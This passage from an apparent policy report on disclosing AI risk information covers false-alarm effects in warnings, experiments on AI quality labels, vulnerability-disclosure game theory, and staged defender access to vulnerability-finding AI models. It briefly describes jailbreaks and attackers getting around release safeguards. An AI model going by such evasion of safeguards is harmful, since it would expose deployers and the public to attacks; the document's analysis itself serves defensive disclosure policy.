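The two results may be compatible, as the table's invented figures illustrate. A developer with a reputation of 5% loses 2 points after a false alarm but gains 16 after a correct warning, so it has little to lose by warning. A developer at 30% has some influence to protect, which gives it more reason to hold back. This fits the finding by Alizamir and colleagues that an agency with a low reputation downplays the risk more as its reputation improves.

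When an agency issues warnings at low probabilities, people may continue to distrust it. Akakpo and colleagues compared several real flood forecasts and found that when the forecasts included unrealistic extreme scenarios, the agency could get stuck issuing many false alerts that few people believed. An AI developer could have the same problem if its testers relied on situations that no deployer would ever meet. Better tests would help it more than changing how readily it issues warnings.

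### Warnings in the laboratory

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested how people respond to forecasts in a game with the same structure as the running example. Each of 240 students played 100 rounds. In every round, a player either paid a fixed cost, which was 75 tokens for half of the players and 25 for the others, or risked losing 100 tokens. They all knew that the loss would occur in about half of the rounds.

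Some players got no further information. Others saw the exact probability of a loss in each round, a recommendation to pay or take the risk, or both. The recommendation followed the cost-loss rule, and the instructions said that following it would earn the most money on average. The recommendation was as useful as the probability to a perfectly rational player who cared only about average earnings.

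Without a forecast, the best choice was to take the risk when protection cost 75 and to buy protection when it cost 25. The table shows how often players made the best choice when the forecast left that choice the same and when the forecast changed it.

| Information | Forecast supports the default (cost 75 / cost 25) | Forecast calls for a change (cost 75 / cost 25) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% / 70% | 22% / 28% |
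| Recommendation | 86% / 87% | 62% / 68% |
| Probability | 81% / 78% | 88% / 94% |
| Both | 83% / 83% | 82% / 91% |

Players did slightly better with recommendations when the right choice was what they would have done anyway, but much better with probabilities when they had to change course. A deployer that normally takes no protective action with its chatbot is like the players who faced a cost of 75. When protection was the right choice, those players chose it 88% of the time if they saw the probability and 62% of the time if they saw only the recommendation.

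Bolton and Katok attribute much of this gap to the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop heeding warnings after too many have proved wrong. The more wrong forecasts players had seen, the less likely they were to abandon the default when a forecast called for it. The effect appeared with every type of forecast but was larger when players saw only a recommendation. A recommendation alone sounds certain, so a player who follows it and wastes 75 tokens may conclude that the forecaster is unreliable. A player who saw a probability of 80% knew that the tokens would be wasted one time in five.

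In a second study with 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some players exactly how they had derived the recommendation from the cost, the loss and the probability. They found little evidence that explaining the method could replace giving the probability.

Stating the probability could reduce deployers' costs more than eliminating false alarms would. Suppose deployers respond to warnings from the 90%/10% test as often as these players did and never mitigate after a clean result. Their expected cost is then about 6.7 if the developer gives only a recommendation and 5.2 if it states the probability. If the developer still gave only a recommendation but eliminated every false alarm, the cost would be about 5.5, assuming deployers still obeyed 62% of warnings.

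### Warnings in the field

In the United States, about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different shares of false alarms. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in this share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

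They also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant detecting fewer tornadoes. This supports weighing both error rates when choosing a test.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done when they heard a warning, which casualty figures don't show. They surveyed residents within a month of severe weather in their area. The odds that a resident had taken some protective action were about 18% lower for every ten-percentage-point increase in the county's share of false warnings.

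Residents didn't seem to know how often the warnings were false. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, even though more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. A county's actual share of false warnings did not predict what its residents believed, after adjustment for other factors. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their finding on behaviour, and it is hard to see how people could react to a rate they don't perceive. Residents may react to individual bad experiences without keeping count, or the counties may differ in some way that the survey missed.

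*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. It used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether residents protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. But about 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the past five years had been false, so the sample contained few people who were used to accurate warnings.

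In 2015 the psychologists LeClerc and Joslyn published a laboratory study of winter weather warnings. PreventionWeb describes it as the first evidence that false alarms make people less likely to comply, but Lim and colleagues cite it as evidence against a strong effect, because compliance did not rise significantly when the share of false alarms was lower. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included a probability, which agrees with Bolton and Katok.

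Laboratory experiments show a clearer cry wolf effect than field studies do. Trainor and colleagues note that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods found no such effect. One likely reason is that people in experiments get better feedback. Bolton and Katok's players saw the outcome of every round within seconds, whereas the National Weather Service has no procedure for telling the public that a warning was false, and many people never find out. Sheltering from a tornado for half an hour is also a small inconvenience compared with the danger, while a player who heeded a false alarm could lose 75 tokens.

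By this reasoning, the cry wolf effect among AI deployers should depend on how they respond to warnings. An airline that pays employees to check its chatbot's answers will soon notice if they never find a mistake, and it will have spent real money on the checks, much like a player in the laboratory. If the airline switches the chatbot off instead, it never learns whether the warning was right. False alarms should therefore damage developers' credibility most among deployers that use human review.

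A developer may be able to limit the damage after a false alarm. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises agencies to explain why each false alarm happened. People who understand the reason will usually respond as readily to the next warning. An AI developer could, for instance, tell deployers that a warning came from a fault in the test, which the developer has since corrected. Bolton and Katok, by contrast, tried explaining the method in advance.

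### People who are afraid to warn

The people who notice a hazard may worry about their own reputation as well as their employer's. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants, in which people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They feared that if nothing happened, others would call them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. The pattern appeared in American and Chinese samples, and among local policymakers, legal experts and AI researchers.

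People were more reluctant to give a warning when they would be the only one doing so and when the risk was speculative, with no objective evidence. Both conditions are common in AI safety, where an employee may suspect that a model has a dangerous ability that no existing test measures.

The fear is reasonable. In the running example, an employee who reports a hazard whenever its probability is above 0.2 may be wrong up to four times in five and still be giving good advice. A manager who judges employees by how often their warnings come true will teach them to wait until the probability is much higher. It would be fairer to judge a warning by the evidence available when the employee gave it.

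Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously. This removes the fear of blame, but readers can't check an anonymous person's record, so they have less reason to believe the warning. A standing panel could avoid this problem by issuing warnings in its own name and keeping its members' views secret. Readers could then judge the panel by its record.

### What people do with information about AI quality

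Most of the evidence so far concerns weather and laboratory games. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied people choosing between AI systems of unknown quality. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions on spotting fake hotel reviews, approving loans and recognising skin cancer in photographs. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned money for every correct answer and found out after each decision whether it was right.

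Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Depending on the condition, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. The label was high for every good system and a third of the poor ones, so any system with a low label was poor. The researchers replaced the systems after every decision, so participants could learn how common poor systems were but could not find a good one and stick with it.

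| Poor systems out of ten | Chance of a correct answer from a random system | Chance of a correct answer from a system with a high label | Extra correct answers per ten decisions among people who saw labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

Earlier research suggested that participants would be right about 55% of the time on their own. At that accuracy, delegating when there were six poor systems was a mistake without the label but a good choice with it, so the label should have led more people to delegate. But people who saw labels delegated about as often as people who didn't. Those who saw labels earned more because they picked better systems when they delegated.

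Participants were bad at judging when to delegate. When three systems were poor, they delegated 60% of decisions but should have delegated nearly all. When nine were poor, they delegated 33% but should have delegated almost none. These figures combine participants who saw labels with those who didn't. Participants overestimated the number of poor systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback barely helped.

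In the last condition, nine systems were poor, but 30 participants also saw a second rating, for the quality of the data behind each system. The two ratings together let them identify the good system with certainty. They almost always chose it when they delegated, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. On the rest, they relied on their own much less accurate judgement, and so got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had always delegated to the good system.

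Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI regardless of the ratings. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations. But missing information can't have been the main problem, so a more detailed report would probably not have helped.

### Stating a risk as a number or a range

Developers often can't give a single number for a risk. A related experiment with 610 people shows how users may respond to a range instead. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and one worth 35 that an AI system had personalised with their data. Personalisation carried a risk that the data would leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then charge them 30 coins more in the next stage.

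Half of the participants knew that the probability of a leak was 30%, while the others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. At 30%, personalisation was worth 26 coins on average. Even at 50% it was worth 20, the same as the standard basket, so participants who cared only about average earnings had no reason to refuse it.

To separate worries about privacy from worries about money, the researchers gave a third of each group a neutral version, in which a lottery rather than a leak could trigger the same price increase with the same probability. The other participants faced a possible leak of either their answers about preferences, such as their attitude to risk, or their age, gender and income.

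When participants knew the probability, about half chose personalisation in each of the three versions. When they knew only the range, 56% chose it in the neutral version, 42% when their preferences might leak and 34% when their personal details might. The drop from 56% to 42% is only just statistically significant, and the difference between 42% and 34% could be due to chance.

A range therefore deterred people only when the risk was a leak. Erlei and colleagues suspect that participants assumed a probability near the top of the range, where even a slight dislike of leaks was enough to change their decision. This may not apply to the airline's refund problem, since wrong answers about refunds mostly cost money. A company worried about its chatbot revealing customers' data might react more like the participants who faced a leak.

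Participants would also pay to remove the risk. The researchers offered them a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The label could save them at most 15 coins, but those who had chosen personalisation offered 17.7 on average, and the others 13.6. Real labels would probably sell for less, because no auditor can guarantee that a leak will never happen.

Developers could exploit such reactions. Suppose the best estimate of the probability of a data leak is 0.15, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.3, and deployers who see only the range act on its upper end. A developer that sells monitoring would publish only the range, because 0.3 is above 0.2, the threshold at which deployers pay for protection. A developer that wants to discourage mitigation would publish only the 0.15, which is below the threshold. An honest report would give both the estimate and the range, so that deployers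 know how uncertain the estimate is. The experiment did not test reports that give both.

### How much detail to give

Erlei and colleagues suggest that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than complex, fully detailed reports. Their results support this only when good systems are common. When nine out of ten systems were poor, the accuracy label alone added 0.3 correct answers per ten decisions, while both ratings together added 3, because participants could use the second rating to identify the one good system among the four with high accuracy labels. Detail is worth adding if it helps deployers distinguish a hazardous model from a benign one, and deployers need more detail when there are more hazardous models on the market.

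It also has to be in a form that people can use. Bolton and Katok's results favour a report that gives both a probability and a recommendation, which captured most of the benefit of each. A developer can adapt the recommendation to deployers with different costs. After a warning from the 90%/10% test, for example, it could write: "About half of the models that fail this test are hazardous. Pay for protection if it costs less than half of the loss it would prevent." The deployer whose mitigation costs 20 would then pay, and the one whose mitigation costs 60 would not. A specialist checking the claim would also need the test's error rates and the assumed prior, which could go in an appendix.

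### Using AI is not the same as paying for protection

The two AI experiments measured whether people would use a system, but the airline has already decided to use its chatbot and must choose whether to pay for human review. Fully informed people delegated only 58% of decisions, which could mean two very different things for mitigation.

If those people distrusted AI, deployers like them will buy too much protection. For example, deployers who pay for review after 42% of the clean results from the 90%/10% test raise their expected cost from 4.6 to about 11, which is more than the 10 they would lose without any test. Reassuring them would then be more urgent than catching more hazards.

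If the participants were instead following habit, similar deployers will buy too little protection, because they are used to letting the chatbot run. If they ignore 42% of warnings, their expected cost rises only to about 6.9. Bolton and Katok's results point towards habit, since players who got only a recommendation often kept the default when they should have changed. But those players were not dealing with AI, and distrust of AI could easily outweigh habit in a company that has already had an embarrassing failure.

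An experiment could separate distrust of AI from habit by giving people an AI system that is already running and charging them to check its answers. People who distrust AI would pay for checks even after a clean result, while people who stick to their habits would not pay even after a warning.

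## Risk information that attackers can also use

A developer's warning can also reach people who want to exploit the hazard. Suppose the developer reports that the airline's chatbot promises refunds when customers word a question in a certain way. The airline can block that wording, but until it does, any customer who reads the report can use it to get a refund the airline doesn't owe. In the models so far, publishing a result changed only what people knew about a hazard, but here it also makes the harm more likely.

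### Flaws in a model and flaws that a model finds

The refund trick exploits a flaw in the AI model itself. So does a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The developer can often block the trick on its own servers, which protects every deployer that uses them at once. Deployers that run their own copies of the model have to install the fix themselves.

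Attackers can use a working jailbreak immediately, while most deployers can do little with the exact wording except test it on their own systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes its methods and findings but withholds the prompts, reusable templates and code. It reserves the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

AI models can also find flaws in other software, such as a web browser. The AI developer can't fix these flaws. The browser's maker has to write a patch, and its users, many of whom have never dealt with the AI developer, have to install it. Anyone with a similar AI model may find the same flaw, so secrecy protects users only for a while.

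### Who gains when a flaw becomes public

Choi, Fershtman and Gandal model a firm that finds a flaw in its own software (*Network Security: Vulnerabilities and Disclosure Policy*, a 2007 working paper published in 2010). The firm can announce the flaw and release a patch, but attackers can then work out what the patch fixes. Attackers find an unannounced flaw on their own with probability γ, but they are certain to attack if the firm announces it.

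Users differ in how much they depend on the software. Let x, between 0 and 1, be a user's size. The software is worth xV to this user, and an attack costs it xD. Installing the patch costs every user c and prevents the whole loss. After an announcement, a user therefore installs the patch when

xD > c, that is, when x > c/D.

If the firm had stayed silent, the same user would have expected to lose γxD. It prefers the announcement only if the patch costs less than that:

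c < γxD, that is, x > c/(γD).

The second cut-off is higher than the first whenever γ is below 1. For example, if D = 100, c = 25 and γ = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.25 and 0.5.

| User's size | After an announcement | Expected cost with silence / announcement | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Doesn't patch | 50x / 100x | Silence |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Patches | 50x / 25 | Silence |
| Above 0.5 | Patches | 50x / 25 | Announcement |

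A user of size 0.4 pays 25 for the patch because it would otherwise lose 40. But it would have lost only 20 on average if the firm had said nothing, so it would have preferred that the firm not disclose the flaw. A high installation rate therefore doesn't show that users were glad to learn about the flaw.

If users' sizes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the announcement hurts half of them. It still lowers the average cost from 25 to about 21.9, because the largest users gain more than the others lose.

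### When the firm discloses, and when the law should make it

A firm that has already sold the software may not care about these losses. If a firm instead commits to a disclosure policy before the sale, and buyers take the policy into account, it focuses most on the smallest user it wants as a customer, because that user's willingness to pay limits the price.

In a simple version of the model, the software has one flaw for certain and costs nothing to produce. If the firm stays silent, a user of size x will pay up to x(V − γD). The firm does best to sell to the larger half of users, for a profit of (V − γD)/4. If it discloses and its smallest customer installs the patch, a user will pay up to xV − c, and the firm's highest profit is (V − c)²/(4V). Disclosure is more profitable when

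γ > (c/D) × (2 − c/V).

With V = 200 and the numbers above, the right-hand side is about 0.47, so the firm discloses if attackers have a 50% chance of finding the flaw themselves, but not if they have a 40% chance.

When patches are expensive, the smallest customer won't install one. Disclosure then only exposes that customer to more attacks, so the firm always prefers not to disclose. The next table shows what happens if a law forces firms to disclose when they otherwise wouldn't. Welfare is the firm's profit plus the buyers' gains.

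| Cost of patch | γ | Does the smallest customer patch? | Welfare with silence | Welfare with forced disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | Yes | 60 | 57.4 |
| 60 | 0.7 | No | 48.8 | 45.5 |
| 60 | 0.9 | No | 41.3 | 45.5 |

This matches Choi and colleagues' finding that mandatory disclosure raises welfare in one region and lowers it in two. When the patch costs 25, every customer would install it, and the firm's profit is two thirds of welfare under either policy, so if the firm prefers silence, silence is also best overall. When the patch costs 60, the firm ignores the gains from disclosure to large customers, who would have patched. Those gains outweigh the small customers' losses only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway.

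*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 model by Canann with a similar result. In that model, disclosure helps only if attackers can find flaws so easily that they would attack even without it, and enough users still patch. AI makes flaws easier to find, which raises γ and strengthens the case for disclosure, though disclosure doesn't help users who can't install a patch.

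Lam (2014), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Investments in Cybersecurity*, assumes that announcing a flaw barely changes the chance of an attack. Even then, the firm discloses the flaw only if users with the skills to protect themselves will take precautions. Lam also finds that a firm liable for all damage spends too much on finding flaws after release and too little on preventing them. Suppose a user who knows about a flaw can spend 20 to avoid a loss of 100. Finding the flaw saves the firm 100 in compensation but saves society only 80, because the firm doesn't pay for the user's precautions. A safety standard combined with partial liability can correct both spending mistakes.

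### How long the vendor should have

An outsider often finds the flaw and has to decide when to publish it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) distinguishes full disclosure, telling everyone at once, from coordinated disclosure, telling the vendor privately and publishing after a delay.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator that decides how long to wait before disclosing a vulnerability and a vendor that decides how fast to write the patch. Left alone, the vendor usually takes too long because users bear much of the harm, but a deadline speeds it up.

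Suppose writing a patch in T weeks costs the vendor 800/T, because faster work needs more staff. Users lose 8 a week while the flaw is secret, and 40 a week if it becomes public before the patch is ready. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses. Without a deadline, it minimises its own cost, 800/T + 2T, by taking 20 weeks. The total cost to everyone, 800/T + 8T, is lowest at 10 weeks.

| Coordinator publishes | Patch is ready after | Total cost |
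|---|---|---|
| At once | 8.9 weeks | 447 |
| After 4 weeks | 8.9 weeks | 319 |
| After 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 160 |
| Never | 20 weeks | 200 |

In this example, a 10-week deadline works because the vendor would rather finish on time than face the extra losses. A 4-week deadline is worse than none, because the vendor can't profitably work that fast and users spend almost five weeks exposed to a public flaw.

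Landolt and colleagues give 90 days, sometimes with 30 more, as the industry norm for delaying disclosure of a flaw. They argue that the delay works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the vendor can patch it before attackers rediscover it, and users can update before attackers turn the patch into an attack. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. Landolt and colleagues report that attackers used to need days or weeks to turn a patch into a working attack and now need hours.

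Suppose attackers get better at finding flaws, so that users lose 32 a week instead of 8 while the flaw is secret. Setting the best deadline now lowers the total cost only from 400 to 376, because publication adds little to the losses the vendor already faces. Coordinators would need another way to hurry vendors, such as fines or help with writing patches.

### How informing defenders can backfire

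An attacker may also change its plans because it knows that defenders have information. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) construct games in which this change leaves the defender worse off, even though its adviser is accurate and wants to help.

In one game, a defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in, or decline to guess. A wrong guess is disastrous, so an uninformed defender declines. The attacker then does best with the milder of two attacks, and the defender's payoff is 3. If the attacker knows that an adviser will privately tell the defender the truth, it expects a correct guess and switches to the harsher attack. The defender then guesses correctly, but its payoff is only 2.

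The second game is closer to a public safety report. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can't tell which. The table gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| What the attacker does | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Launches a major attack | 0 / –2 | –10 / 3 |
| Launches a minor attack | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Stays away | 3 / 2 | 3 / 0 |

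Without information about the defender's strength, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2. If an adviser can prove how strong the defender is, it always does so when the defender is strong, because the attacker then stays away. But the attacker then takes silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack, so the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to –3.5.

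This is the unraveling process from the section on withheld results, where it helped deployers draw conclusions from a developer's silence, except that attackers now draw the conclusions. A public register of companies that have passed a security test could help attackers in the same way, by showing them which companies haven't passed.

The adviser can restore the payoff of 2 by committing never to reveal anything. A promise isn't enough, because the adviser gains by breaking it after learning that a defender is strong. A testing company could make the commitment harder to break by signing contracts that forbid it to publish any client's result, good or bad.

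Mattsson and colleagues use games to prove that informing a defender can do harm, but they don't show that it often does. The harm also depends on attackers holding back when they are unsure. Criminals who use cheap automated tools to attack every company they can reach would learn nothing useful from the adviser's silence.

### Different details for different readers

A report may lose its value to defenders if it reaches everybody. Mattsson and colleagues give the example of two players searching for treasure hidden in one of two places. If only one player knows the right place, that player gets 75% of the treasure on average. If both know, each gets half, the same as if neither knew.

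They also prove a more general limit on public advice. In almost all games where one side's loss is the other's gain, the attacker's best strategy is much easier to compute once the defender's is known. An adviser therefore can't always give defenders all the information they need without also giving equally capable attackers what they need. One possible solution is to screen the people who get the advice.

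Another way is to publish only the facts that help defenders. A third game has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation helps only the defender in the first two and only the attacker in the other two. Announcing the situation every time gives the defender 0.5 on average, no more than saying nothing. Announcing only the first two raises this to 0.75. Similarly, an AI developer could name the setting that turns off a faulty feature without explaining how to exploit the fault.

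When there are no attackers, a coarse grade is harmless only if it doesn't change any deployer's decision. But a developer may accept some worse decisions by deployers to keep risk information from attackers. New York's disclosure law allows some of this by letting developers redact information that affects cybersecurity.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed that AI developers and others report models' dangerous new abilities to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to agencies and companies that could prepare defences before the public learned of the abilities. The paper warns that vague definitions could lead companies to report too much, for fear of liability, and overwhelm the coordinator.

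Private warnings can also leak. Suppose 100 deployers each lose 100 if attackers exploit a flaw. Only 50 of them can protect themselves, at a cost of 20 each. Attackers have a 50% chance of finding the flaw on their own and will certainly attack if the warning leaks.

| Who gets the details | Total expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5,000 |
| The 50 that can protect themselves, if each has a 1% chance of leaking | 4,490 |
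| The same 50, if each has a 2% chance of leaking | 5,090 |
| Everybody, including attackers | 6,000 |

Telling the 50 is worthwhile only if each has less than about a 1.8% chance of leaking the details. If all 100 could protect themselves in time, publishing the details would cost only 2,000, and there would be no reason to keep them secret.

Hall and colleagues describe a broad consensus among security researchers that a system's security should not depend on hiding how it works. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and designers learn from one another's mistakes. Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy can slow attackers down, and note that most of the field favours disclosure in stages. Researchers disagree mainly about how long each stage should last and who counts as a defender.

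### Giving defenders the model first

When an AI model can find thousands of flaws, its developer can't arrange a separate disclosure for each, but it can give defenders the model before everyone else. Landolt and colleagues calculate how long this head start should be.

In their game, an AI company first commits to a period during which only the defender has its new model, while the attacker keeps using the previous one. The game lasts 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from a shipped patch. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on which AI model is used.

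Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of these probabilities, so they asked GPT-5.1 to simulate a panel of five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. The estimated weekly chance of building an attack was 14% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% for its successor, Claude Mythos Preview. The estimated chance of writing a patch rose less, from 24% to 31%.

The average time for each step is 1 divided by its probability. Adding up the steps, and leaving out attacks based on shipped patches, gives these averages:

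| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks until the attacker is ready | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender | 11.7 | 10.2 |

If both sides get the new model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead doubles from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1 weeks. If only the defender gets it, the defender leads by 1.5 weeks.

The full calculation confirms this. When the attacker and defender both move from GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models compared, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly change. When there are two flaws at once, the company's best choice is to give the defender the new model 24 weeks early. Compared with releasing it to everyone, this lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and saves the defender about as much as it would lose in 3.5 weeks of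 attacks on a completely unpatched system.

Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation for a single flaw with different values for the panel's estimates. Giving the defender early access was best in 95% of cases for Mythos Preview and in at least 80% for each earlier model. The best length of early access was less certain, but it was typically 12 weeks for Mythos Preview.

The 24 weeks also depend on how much the company loses from each week of delay. Landolt and colleagues chose that value from the range where the resulting head start was neither zero nor the maximum. They present the result as support for early access, not as a precise schedule. Their model has one defender, who never leaks anything, and one AI company. If a competitor releases an equally capable AI model after 10 weeks, the head start ends then, even if the first company planned a longer one. Their model also leaves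 out safeguards that would let a company release an AI model publicly but block its most dangerous uses.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview first. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to look for flaws in their software. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws this way before the model's public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

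Firefox is well suited to early access because it can update itself, so most users can patch with almost no effort. In Choi and colleagues' model, this means that c/D, the cost of patching relative to the damage from an attack, is close to zero, and few users lose when a patch reveals the flaw. A hospital that has to test every update on its medical equipment is much worse off, so Mozilla's success doesn't show that Glasswing would help the hospital as much.

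The number of flaws fixed also doesn't measure how many attacks Mozilla prevented, because nobody knows how many of the 271 an attacker would have found. In a June 2026 review of the public evidence, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but said its practical gain in finding them was unclear. If that gain is small, early access helps defenders less than Landolt and colleagues' panel assumed.

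The head start was shorter than 24 weeks. On 9 June, about two months after the restricted launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. According to the company's announcement, safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore kept part of their advantage after the release, as long as attackers couldn't get around the safeguards.

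OpenAI also staged access to its Astra model, announcing a broad release that would at first limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Software makers outside such programmes have to wait, though attackers may be just as interested in their products. Small companies with no security team might be the least likely to get this help, even if they might benefit most from it.

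### The PHP2Shell leak

PHP is a programming language that, by one estimate, runs 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. The Next Web reported that researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

The information became public before the fixes were ready. TechTarget reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, and that many people feared attackers with AI would act before the patches were in place. According to SC Media UK, by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

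The leak put site owners in the worst row of the deadline example, where a flaw is public and no patch exists. But unlike in the example, they could protect themselves by limiting access, which required no patch or technical details. If limiting access costs a site 2 a day and a break-in would cost it 100, the site should limit access on any day when the chance of a break-in is above 2%. A leaked rumour about flaws in 70% of websites could easily raise an owner's estimate above that.

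The lack of mass attacks in the first five days is weak evidence that early leaks are harmless. Site owners took unusual precautions because they knew about the leak, and some attackers may have broken in unnoticed. The episode does show that a warning about such common software is hard to keep private, because so many people have to help fix the software.

### The cryptography statement of 5 December

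On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They urged everyone to move faster to the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They said there was no immediate threat.

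Earlier, in July, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* publicly described how Mythos Preview had found attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so D was zero. Publishing them therefore did no harm, and it let other researchers check the work. The December weaknesses affect cryptography that people still rely on, so the companies had good reason to treat them differently.

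Even announcing that a weakness exists helps attackers somewhat. Suppose a search costs an attacker $10 and, if the weakness exists, has a 50% chance of finding it and earning $100. An attacker who thinks there is a 5% chance that the weakness exists expects to earn $2.50, which is less than the search costs, so they don't search. Once they are sure it exists, the expected earnings rise to $50. Ruling out algorithms also helps attackers by narrowing the search. If an attacker thinks that one of ten algorithms is weak and that each is equally likely to be the one, ruling out five doubles the chance of picking the weak one first.

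However, the companies had to say that the post-quantum standards were not affected, because deployers need to know that the systems they are switching to are safe. This resembles the third game above, in which the adviser reveals what defenders can use and withholds the rest.

Deployers couldn't check the findings, but they had some reasons to believe them. The two companies are competitors, and both brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. That is expensive, and a company that considered the weaknesses trivial would have had less reason to do it. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Deployers who trust the agency can rely on its confirmation without seeing the evidence.

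The US government and the two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, may have disagreed about whether to continue the cryptography research. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

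Who is right depends largely on γ. If foreign laboratories would find the weaknesses within months, stopping the research would give up the defenders' head start. If no one besides these two companies could find them for years, each new discovery would create a secret that spies might steal. Both companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that γ is high, although they may have better models than anyone else. Both have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, which lowers the risk of theft but can't prevent rediscovery.

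### What deployers can do without the details

A vague warning is useful if one measure protects every system that might have the flaw. Suppose each deployer has ten systems, and one has a flaw that would cost the deployer 100 in an attack. If a public report names the system, the deployer can fix it for 20, but any deployer that doesn't fix it will certainly be attacked. If the warning is vague, attackers have a 50% chance of finding the flaw.

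A deployer that gets only the vague warning estimates a 5% chance of losing 100 through any particular system. That chance is below its threshold of 20%, so it won't pay 20 to fix any of them. But if it can protect all ten at once for 40, it should, because it otherwise expects to lose 50.

Which report is better overall depends on how many deployers will act. Suppose 30 out of 100 do nothing whatever they hear.

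| Report | Cost to the 70 that act if they can | Cost to the other 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the flawed system | 1,400 | 3,000 | 4,400 |
| Vague, and one measure protects everything | 2,800 | 1,500 | 4,300 |
| Vague, and each system needs its own fix | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |

The vague warning is better if one measure protects everything and more than about 29% of deployers won't act. If each system needs its own fix, the vague warning is no better than silence, and the developer should either give the details privately or prepare a fix before it publishes anything.

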